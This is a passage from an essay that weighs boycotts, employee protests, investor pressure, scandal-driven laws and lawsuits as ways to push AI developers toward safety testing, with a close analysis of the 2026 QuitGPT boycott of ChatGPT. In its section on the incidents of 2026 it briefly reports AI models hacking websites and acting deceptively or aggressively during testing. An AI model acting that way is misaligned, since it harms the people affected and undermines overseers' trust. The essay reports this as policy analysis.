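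Specific demands are harder to write for AI while there is no agreed standard of testing. Chicken campaigners had a similar problem when they wanted companies to use healthier breeds before scientists had worked out which breeds those were. They asked companies to promise that by 2024 they would use whichever breeds an independent certifier approved once the research was finished. AI companies could similarly promise to run, from a fixed date, whatever tests an independent body approves, and to publish the results. Campaigners and companies would both need to trust that body, and a company would have good reason to fear committing to tests that might prove expensive.

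A deadline matters because companies and governments can agree to a demand and then delay. Pi and colleagues describe a dispute over an algorithm that Idaho used to set disabled people's care budgets. The state agreed in 2017 to replace it, but by 2026 had not fully done so. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat enforcing a promise as a separate stage that needs its own plan. With a deadline, campaigners know when to check whether a company has kept its promise, and journalists have a story if it hasn't.

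The risk summaries for internal models, which large developers send to California's emergency office but not to the public, would make a good target for a campaign. The campaign could ask each developer to publish its summaries by June 30, 2027, with any details that would help an attacker removed. Publishing them would take little extra work because they would already be written, and anyone could check on July 1 whether they were online.

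## The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

The animal charities wear companies down with steady pressure, whereas QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to stop using ChatGPT, drew most of its strength from one burst of anger in early 2026. Within three days, OpenAI had rewritten part of a contract with the Pentagon.

### From a donation to a contract

The QuitGPT campaign began as a political protest. Activists started it after public records showed that Greg Brockman and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a committee supporting Donald Trump (TechRadar, *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*). The organizers wrote on their website that they wanted chief executives to "think twice before they get in bed with Trump". They later told Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, that their first Instagram post got 20 million views (*Raving Against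 the Machine*).

Meanwhile, Anthropic was arguing with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow Claude's use for "all lawful purposes" or lose its contract (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). Dario Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Hegseth called the company a "supply-chain risk", a label usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, Sam Altman, who had earlier supported Anthropic's stand, announced that OpenAI would supply models for the Pentagon's classified network.

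Users spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" across Reddit and X and posted guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude. OpenAI had already changed its terms by the time demonstrators gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on March 3.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's original contract with the Defense Department, which the company excerpted in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Data brokers sell people's locations, browsing histories and financial details, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the word "private" would have left such data available to the Pentagon.

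Altman asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract. On Monday, March 2, OpenAI published two additional sentences. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home, and the second extends the ban to tracking people with "commercially acquired" personal information. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. Altman told staff that the company should not have rushed the announcement, which "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

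The new wording closed the gap for data bought from brokers but left other gaps open. An agency that collected Americans' messages while watching a foreigner could argue that it had not "intentionally" surveilled those Americans. Commentators disagreed about how a court would read the clause. OpenAI added no new terms on weapons, so the contract still barred the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI argued that its models could not power such weapons because it supplied the models only through the cloud.

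### Uninstalls and downloads

Most news reports led with a 295% rise in US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app on Saturday, February 28, compared with the day before. Lee (2026) reported the figure in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* for Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. It measures the change in daily uninstalls, not the share of users who deleted the app. If 1 user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, about 4 in 1,000 do after a 295% rise.

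Uninstalls averaged about three times their usual level over the four days to March 3. If 1 in 1,000 users normally deleted the app each day, a rate invented for illustration, about 12 in 1,000 would have deleted it over that period instead of 4, and OpenAI would have lost about 0.8% of its US app users to the protest. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and some of these people may have kept using the website.

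Lee compared the 295% with an average daily change of 9% over the previous month. Uninstalls cannot normally grow by 9% every day, because they would multiply thirteenfold in a month. Daily percentage changes can have a positive average even when a number only fluctuates. If uninstalls rise from 100 to 150 and fall back to 100, the changes are +50% and −33%, which average about 8%.

Downloads show a smaller loss for ChatGPT and a large gain for Claude:

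| Change in US downloads from the day before | Friday, February 27 | Saturday, February 28 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +14% | −13% |
| Claude | +37% | +51% |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days. ChatGPT's fell another 5% on Sunday, but because they had risen on Friday, they ended the weekend only about 6% below Thursday's level. A buycott of Claude seems to have begun before the boycott of ChatGPT. OpenAI announced its deal late on Friday, so Claude's jump that day probably came more from people siding with Anthropic against the government than from anger at OpenAI.

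Appfigures estimated that by Monday Claude had 149,000 daily downloads in the United States and ChatGPT had 124,000, as summarized in daily.dev's *Claude's consumer growth surge continues after Pentagon deal debacle*. Such comparisons favor the smaller product, because most people who wanted ChatGPT already had it. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's.

ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday. Part of that was probably the usual weekend dip, since Lee put the number only 2% below the previous week's level. Visits to ChatGPT's website on Sunday were 17% lower than on Monday, February 23, but the weekend may explain part of that drop too.

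### Counting the boycotters

QuitGPT's own totals were much larger. Futurism, Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026), FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* each reported a total and the kinds of support it included.

| When | Total claimed | Kinds of support | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
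| February | Over 700,000 | Quitting, cancelling a paid plan, spreading the word | Futurism |
| March 3 | Over 1.5 million | Cancelling, sharing boycott messages, registering on the website | Tech Newsday |
| Early March | Over 2.5 million | Cancelling, pledging to stop, sharing news of the boycott | FOX 13 |
| June | 4 million | Website signatures, share counts, app usage data | Tom's Guide |

These totals include people who cost OpenAI no money. The organizers defined taking action, in a footnote on their website, as sharing on social media or joining on the site. Someone who shared a post and kept paying for ChatGPT was counted, and someone who both shared it and joined on the site may have been counted twice. The totals are easy to mistake for cancellations. Psst.org introduced its interview by crediting the campaign with getting over four million people to cancel their subscriptions,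 while the organizers estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, a figure Psst.org had not verified.

At $20 a month, 200,000 subscribers pay $48 million a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) put the maximum value of OpenAI's Pentagon contract at $200 million, though SiliconANGLE describes it as a revision of a one-year deal from June 2025. About 830,000 people would have had to cancel for a year to match $200 million, about four times as many as the organizers claimed.

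*How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) uses a deliberately high guess that 10 million people left and 5% of them had been paying. OpenAI would then lose 500,000 subscribers and $10 million a month, which over a year is 0.4% of the $30 billion it hoped to take in during 2026. That is far below the 20% at which the hypothetical developer would restore its tests.

### What lasted

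In April, Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at the University of Maryland, said OpenAI's active users were "basically flat in the immediate aftermath" of the boycott, while Anthropic's "went way up" (Robert H. Smith School of Business, *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026)). A study he co-wrote found that each major model release since 2023 had coincided with growth across the whole market, and he thought the boycott had also expanded the market by drawing attention to AI assistants in general. But the study's data ended in December 2025, and he gave no figures for the boycott itself.

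A flat number of users can hide a loss if the number would otherwise have grown. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users in late February and was approaching 1 billion at the end of July. It was therefore adding about 20 million a month. If the boycott stopped a month's growth and OpenAI never made it up, the company would have lost about 1.1 million subscribers, given the share of users then paying, or about $260 million a year in revenue. That is more than the maximum value of the contract but less than 1% of the revenue OpenAI hoped for.

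Data on market share look worse for OpenAI. Claude's share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March, while ChatGPT's fell to 38.7%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). But this was ChatGPT's fourth monthly fall in a row, and Alberto noted that its share of the US market had already dropped from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026. ChatGPT's downloads also rose by 8% in March, and an app can lose market share without losing users if its rivals grow faster.

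The protest also faded but did not end. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) cites Sensor Tower data in which uninstalls were up 413% year over year in March and 132% in April. Some of that increase reflects growth in the number of people who had the app.

*ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying subscribers by December. The subscriber figure reported in February was over 50 million. The number of paying subscribers may not have doubled, because the December figure includes business plans and the February figure did not.

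More subscribers also need not mean much more revenue. In April, Futurism reported that OpenAI expected the number of people on its $20 plan to fall by about 80%, to nine million, while an $8 plan attracted 112 million. That implies about 45 million people were paying for the $20 plan. Monthly revenue from the two plans would rise by about a fifth, from $900 million to $1.08 billion, while the number of subscribers more than doubled. OpenAI missed targets for users and revenue, but its deadline for reaching 1 billion weekly users was the end of 2025, before the boycott began.

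Claude's gains lasted longer than Goya's, which vanished within three weeks. Card records from about 28 million Americans show that Claude's paying customers and consumer revenue grew by roughly 75% between January and mid-May, with growth continuing after the March spike, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Some people who tried Claude to make a point may have kept using it because they liked it, while those who bought Goya beans for the same reason may not have needed more.

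### Other reasons to choose Claude

Claude's growth began before OpenAI signed anything. Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements in February that mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and it reported a significant bump in sign-ups after the game, according to Fast Company (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before the commercials and stayed in the top 10 afterwards. Lee, however, found that on February 22 Claude was still more than 20 places below the top spot, which it reached six days later. If Lee is right, the effect of the advertising had largely worn off by February 22, and the dispute explains more of the surge.

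Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and its tool for office tasks, Cowork, also helped drive subscriptions from January. BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising* reports that, in card records from the firm Indagari, the number of new subscribers rose especially fast between late January, when the press began covering the feud, and Amodei's refusal on February 26. Those subscribers could not have been protesting against OpenAI's contract, which did not yet exist. Some may have admired Anthropic's stand, and others may have wanted the tools. The same records show that OpenAI was still gaining paid subscribers rapidly.

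Spending patterns suggest that people chose Claude for its tools more than in protest. In March, paying customers spent an average of $63 on Claude and $22 on ChatGPT, according to Frommer's *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI*. A protester replacing a $20 subscription would normally spend about the same as before, so the higher average probably comes mostly from heavy users. Frommer dates the upturn in spending on Claude to the end of 2025, before the boycott. Claude's rate of customer loss had also fallen by 20 percentage points over seven months, according to Apptopia (2026). Egan and colleagues' card-payment study also linked switching mainly to new models.

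The daily figures moved with the news, so the dispute did have an effect of its own. Google's Gemini was not involved in the dispute, and its US downloads rose by 9% over the two days in which Claude's doubled, so general enthusiasm for AI can't account for most of Claude's jump. Nobody can tell from these data how many of the people who downloaded Claude that weekend were still paying for it in May, or how many would have found it by then anyway.

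Anthropic's total revenue is a poor measure of the boycott. It grew from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April, but most of the growth came from businesses, as Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* explains.

### How the five premises fared

The public learned of the contract at once because the president, the defense secretary and both chief executives announced their decisions themselves. Nobody needed a leak, or an expert to interpret a test result. The story was also easy to summarize, since one company refused the Pentagon and its rival signed. That summary left out OpenAI's claim to have secured much the same limits Anthropic had wanted, and people may have reacted more strongly because they hadn't heard it.

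Many people blamed OpenAI, especially those who already disliked Trump. The organizers described ChatGPT's users as young and progressive, which made them a receptive audience for a complaint about a Republican donor. Partisanship helped the boycott, but the polls on Anthropic and Hegseth show that it also limited how far the blame could spread.

Joining the boycott was unusually easy. Claude was a close substitute at the same basic price, and Anthropic had recently added a way to import a user's saved memories from another assistant. The historian Rutger Bregman, who promoted the boycott, wrote that speeding up OpenAI's decline would take "10 seconds of your time" (Irish Examiner, *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*). Yet the great majority of ChatGPT's users stayed. Even if all 2.5 million supporters claimed in March had quit, they would have made up less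 than 0.3% of its weekly users.

The boycott only partly tested the premise about strangers. Autonomous weapons would mostly harm people who had never dealt with OpenAI, but American customers could also worry about the government reading their own data. BP's customers had no similar worry about the oil. OpenAI did lose something, perhaps only a little growth, but it is unclear how much of that loss came from concern for others.

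The hardest question is whether OpenAI became safer. A firmer ban on surveillance protects people from one misuse of its models, but it does not affect whether the company tests them for dangerous abilities. QuitGPT did not ask for such testing. Its organizers wanted executives to stop donating to Trump and to political committees funded by big tech companies, and they wanted the company to refuse to let AI be used for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons.

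### Why OpenAI moved

One argument that customer pressure worked is the speed of OpenAI's response. The company announced the deal on a Friday, one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% on the Saturday, and OpenAI published new terms on the Monday. Altman said that the company wanted to make the point about surveillance clear because of the intense public attention. OpenAI acted long before any loss could appear in its accounts, as a company would if it feared what customers might do next. Under the deterrence theory, early action prompted by such fear counts as a success.

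But customers were not the only ones pressing OpenAI. Almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter, and Altman was preparing to face his staff that Tuesday. The Pentagon also wanted the controversy to end, and its officials spent the weekend insisting that they did not intend to spy on Americans. This all happened within a few days, so nobody outside the company can say whether the uninstalls, the staff or the press coverage mattered most.

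The change also required little of OpenAI, which kept the contract and the revenue. It had already announced a ban on mass domestic surveillance as one of its "red lines", so the new sentences put in writing what it claimed to be doing. The Pentagon accepted them within days, and one of its officials told Axios that they showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The organizers' other demands would have required larger concessions. Ending the donations would have reduced the executives' political influence, and a real ban on autonomous weapons might have lost OpenAI the contract. The organizers still listed both demands in their interview with Psst.org.

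The boycott therefore supports a narrower claim than its admirers make. Public anger can push a developer into a small, quick correction when the complaint is simple, the developer loses little by making the change, and users can easily switch to a good rival. The correction mattered, since the first draft had left Americans' purchased data unprotected. But OpenAI made concessions only where it had little to lose, as the cost calculation in the previous section predicts.

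A safety shortcut can be just as easy to correct and still not prompt a boycott. Three days after amending its contract, while QuitGPT was still growing, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card. QuitGPT did not include this in its list of demands.

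## Staff, investors and lawmakers acting on public anger

QuitGPT's supporters could each cancel a ChatGPT subscription, and they knew about OpenAI's Pentagon contract only from the news. Staff, investors and lawmakers have more power over a developer, and some of them know much more about it. A safety researcher knows whether her team ran a test, an investor can refuse to fund the company's next expansion, and a lawmaker can help make the test compulsory for every developer. If public anger moves these people to act, it can discipline a company that has lost almost no customers.

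### Staff

In 2018 Google was working for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage and help identify targets. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes how thousands of employees signed a petition against the project and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It removed that pledge from its website in February 2025.

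Staff can also act earlier than customers. Pi and colleagues found that professional and employee groups often challenge an AI system before it has harmed anyone, while individuals usually act after a personal loss. Only early action can prevent a catastrophe. Employees who would have run a skipped test also know about the shortcut without a journalist reporting it. The hypothetical developer expected an early release to bring in $300 million from new customers. It would lose that gain if researchers resigned over the skipped tests and the release slipped by as long as the tests would have taken.

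The 2026 protest started as the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept its terms. On February 27, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The letter urged their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. Almost 400 of the first 450 signatures came from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) later put the total at nearly 900 and reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, had left over the dispute.

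The letter failed in its main aim. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on the day Axios reported the letter, and two months later Google agreed to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 Google employees signed a new letter against that deal, but management told staff that the company "proudly" worked with the military. Google's contract says its technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

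Google and OpenAI both faced staff protests, but only OpenAI also faced a large boycott, and it ended up with the stricter contract on surveillance. This suggests that customers won something that employees could not win alone. The timing could also explain the difference, because by the time Google signed, its rivals had accepted similar terms and the government had punished Anthropic for refusing them. OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and the rest may weaken the published promises.

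Employees seem to have less leverage than they did in 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blamed layoffs and Google's decision to shut down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists. A Google DeepMind researcher said some colleagues did not know about the new letter.

These protests were about military uses, not skipped tests, though the Google contract did involve safeguards: the company agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called the terms "shameful". Staff may influence safety testing most by giving information to people with more power. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding safety standards, citing "multiple whistleblower accounts" and that summer's AI incidents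 (ARI 2026).

### Investors

Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors who damage it. Anthropic's filing to go public, on October 26, 2026, gives its shareholders almost no such power, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to defeat all other shareholders combined.

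The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. A founder who had done so would lose only a fifth as much from a fall in the share price, so angry investors would have less influence on her. But the arrangement also protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to skip tests and release models sooner. Whether it makes the company safer depends on the founders and trustees. The founders' control ends if the holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it.

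Investors who cannot outvote a company's leaders can still refuse to buy its shares, which matters most when the company needs money. Suppose the hypothetical developer, worth $200 billion, wants to raise $20 billion by selling new shares. If a safety scandal makes investors value it 5% lower while its real prospects stay the same, it has to give them a larger part of the company for the same money, which costs its existing owners about $950 million. At the 15% chance of a backlash used earlier, the expected loss is about $140 million, nearly half of what the company saves by skipping its tests. A company that can pay for its own growth avoids this loss, but Character.AI could not do so and went bankrupt.

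The 5% figure is invented, and investors would value the company less only if they expected the scandal to cost it money. The studies of share prices found that wronging strangers costs a company little beyond fines and damages. Investors therefore mostly pass along pressure from customers, courts and governments. For example, Anthropic told investors in a filing that a federal investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

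### How a scandal becomes a law

Large companies usually get the rules they want, because regulation is technical and few voters are watching. In their book *Billionaire Backlash*, the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that a corporate scandal can change this. Many people already feel that big companies get away with too much, but other issues take up their attention. A scandal reduces a complicated subject to a simple story of wrongdoing that everyone hears at the same time. People then know that others are angry too, which they wouldn't learn from reading a leaflet alone. Politicians who had sided with business or ignored the subject start to fear being seen as opposing the public.

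Culpepper and Lee surveyed nearly 70,000 people over almost a decade. In six countries, they showed some respondents real published articles about corporate scandals and compared their answers with those of people who had not read them. Lee told Grossmann (2026, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*) that readers were fairly consistently more likely to want companies regulated. Lee had expected stories about individual victims to increase this support more than plain accounts of what the company did, but for the most part they did not. That is encouraging for anyone trying to raise concern about skipped safety tests, which may not yet have harmed anyone.

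These are survey experiments, so they probably exaggerate how much people would do about a scandal. They probably exaggerate less than surveys about boycotts do, because supporting a law doesn't require giving up a product. The case studies are better evidence that outrage can change laws.

| Scandal | What followed | Culpepper and Lee's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| In 2010, emails showed Goldman Sachs staff disparaging investments they were selling to clients | Republican resistance to the Dodd-Frank banking bill collapsed within days | Republicans did not want to defend the bank on television |
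| In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how governments obtained data from technology companies | The European Union adopted a strict privacy law, while the US did not | A European bill was already before parliament |
| In 2015, reporters revealed that Exxon had stressed doubts about climate change despite its own scientists' accurate forecasts | In experiments, reading about it made Europeans want more regulation but did not move American Republicans | Americans were already divided by party over climate |
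| In 2018, news broke that Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data | California passed a privacy law | A campaigner was already working to put his own law on the ballot |
| In 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud | Advocates did not get the reform they wanted | Left-leaning media blamed weak rules, and right-leaning media blamed a dishonest founder |

A scandal is therefore more likely to produce a law if both parties give the same account of it and somebody has a proposal ready. It also takes someone stubborn enough to push the proposal through. Culpepper and Lee chose these cases to show what is possible, and Lee accepts that corporate scandals might have only a small effect on average.

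One objection is that public attention fades before lawmakers act or voters reach the polls. Kempf (2026) raised it in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, and Culpepper replied that the underlying opinion exists before the scandal and that media coverage partly reflects what people care about. He also accepts that companies win back some of what they lose. In 2018, for example, Congress exempted more banks from parts of Dodd-Frank, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

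The California campaigner, a property developer named Alastair Mactaggart, found a way to make a law last. In 2018 legislators had passed their own version of his ballot measure, partly because theirs would be easier to amend. Technology companies soon began weakening the legislators' law. In 2020 he put a stricter law on the ballot, with a clause that let lawmakers strengthen it but not weaken it, and about 56% of voters approved it.

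The media scholar Dave Karpf argues that scandals spread through news outlets that people of both parties trust, and that billionaires now own many of these outlets. He points to the Ellison family's purchase of CBS, which broadcasts the investigative program *60 Minutes*. If owners can limit coverage of a story, the public may never get very angry in the first place.

### After the incidents of 2026

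Culpepper predicted in spring 2026 that when AI caused a scandal, large-scale regulation would follow. That summer, AI models hacked websites and acted deceptively or aggressively during testing. Polls already showed broad support for regulation.

#### The government

The executive branch acted first. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a demand of more than 50 pages for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). On October 26, the day Anthropic presented its share sale to investors, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

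The inquiry responds to safety failures, but the FTC can act only against unfair or deceptive conduct that harms consumers. A developer that advertises its caution and then skips its tests may have deceived its customers, but one that never promised to run them would be harder to accuse, so companies have another reason to promise less. Politics may also affect whom the agency pursues. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Trump administration, and it warned investors that it would probably keep facing more government scrutiny than its rivals.

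The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair helps to lead, announced in October that AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. It later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This directly addresses safety shortcuts, but the White House may be able to drop the requirement as quickly as it imposed it.

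#### Congress

Congress has been slower to act. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a floor vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI, none of them yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models.

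- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways they did not intend.

These bills address safety shortcuts more directly than any boycott has. If the hypothetical developer needed a license to release a model, it could not sell the model without running the required tests. The $300 million saving would then gain it nothing, even if few customers would have left over the shortcut. This works only if the regulator requires the right tests and can tell whether the company ran them.

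The objection that public attention fades is only half right so far. Four months after the summer's incidents, lawmakers were still proposing stronger bills, and none of the three would override stricter state laws, which the industry had wanted Congress to block. But any bill Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to come into force.

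California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting by frontier developers, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. These laws show that legislators can act without waiting for a huge scandal. California enacted its law in 2025, so the incidents of 2026 did not prompt it.

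#### Election money

The AI industry has tried to make lawmakers fear it more than they fear voters. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. Its main rival, Public First, supported regulation.

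Sledge (2026) tracked this spending for the Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to a summary of the analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June, though he said the spending had drawn attention to AI.

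A state legislator considering a safety bill may take this as a warning. But the industry's money was less effective in November. Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the midterms, and most of their spending in competitive races supported losing candidates, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The AI groups lost their largest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

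Elections combine many issues, so these results don't establish that voters were punishing the industry for unsafe AI. In a 2024 poll cited in Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI, but a real candidate also has a party and positions on prices, immigration and health care. Those Republicans may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI, and so may Bores. Lawmakers face the same uncertainty when they interpret the results.

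#### Ballot measures

A ballot measure avoids this problem because it covers a single issue, so people can act on their disapproval without changing their party. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Only one town voted in favor of data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which quotes CNBC and Bloomberg.

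But they were not voting about safety testing. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists their concerns as electricity costs, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. Like the Brazilian parents who punished a mayor over their own children's schools, these voters were responding to something that affected them directly. Restricting construction also hurts careful and careless developers equally, so it gives neither a reason to run more safety tests.

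Campaigners disagree about whether AI safety should join this movement. Extinction risk came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that people will turn out for protests about jobs, children, surveillance and data centers, and that safety advocates need these allies. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a movement covering every issue would drop extreme risks when laws were being written. The November votes support both views, since the measures won large majorities but did nothing about testing.

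A state ballot measure would let voters decide a single question that is directly about safety testing. Mactaggart's campaign shows that a ballot measure can work before anyone votes on it, because legislators may pass their own law to head it off. The industry would probably spend heavily against a safety-testing measure, and voters would have less personal reason to support it than to oppose a data center next door.

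#### Lawsuits

Lawsuits can continue even after public anger fades. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a dozen lawsuits accusing OpenAI of contributing to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance through ChatGPT. On October 14, a group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the chatbot's safety. More than a dozen attorneys general have asked the company to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

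Most of these cases concern harm to users, which customers already have a selfish reason to care about. The law can also protect people who don't use the product, who may be able to sue a developer even though they have no subscription to cancel. In the earlier example, each near miss had to cost the careless developer $1 billion to make skipping its tests unprofitable. Damages could cover part of that if the victims could prove their case.

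Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts were unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, which would make them pay for harm their AI caused even if they had been careful. Plaintiffs would instead have the difficult task of proving negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks the negligence rule can still push companies to test more, as it has in computer security.

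Negligence is the legal claim closest to the complaint that a company cut safety corners, but there is no agreed standard for how much testing is reasonable. Evidence of what other developers do can help a court decide. A developer will struggle to justify skipping a biology test that its four competitors run, but if all five have dropped the test, each can cite the others' practice in its defense.
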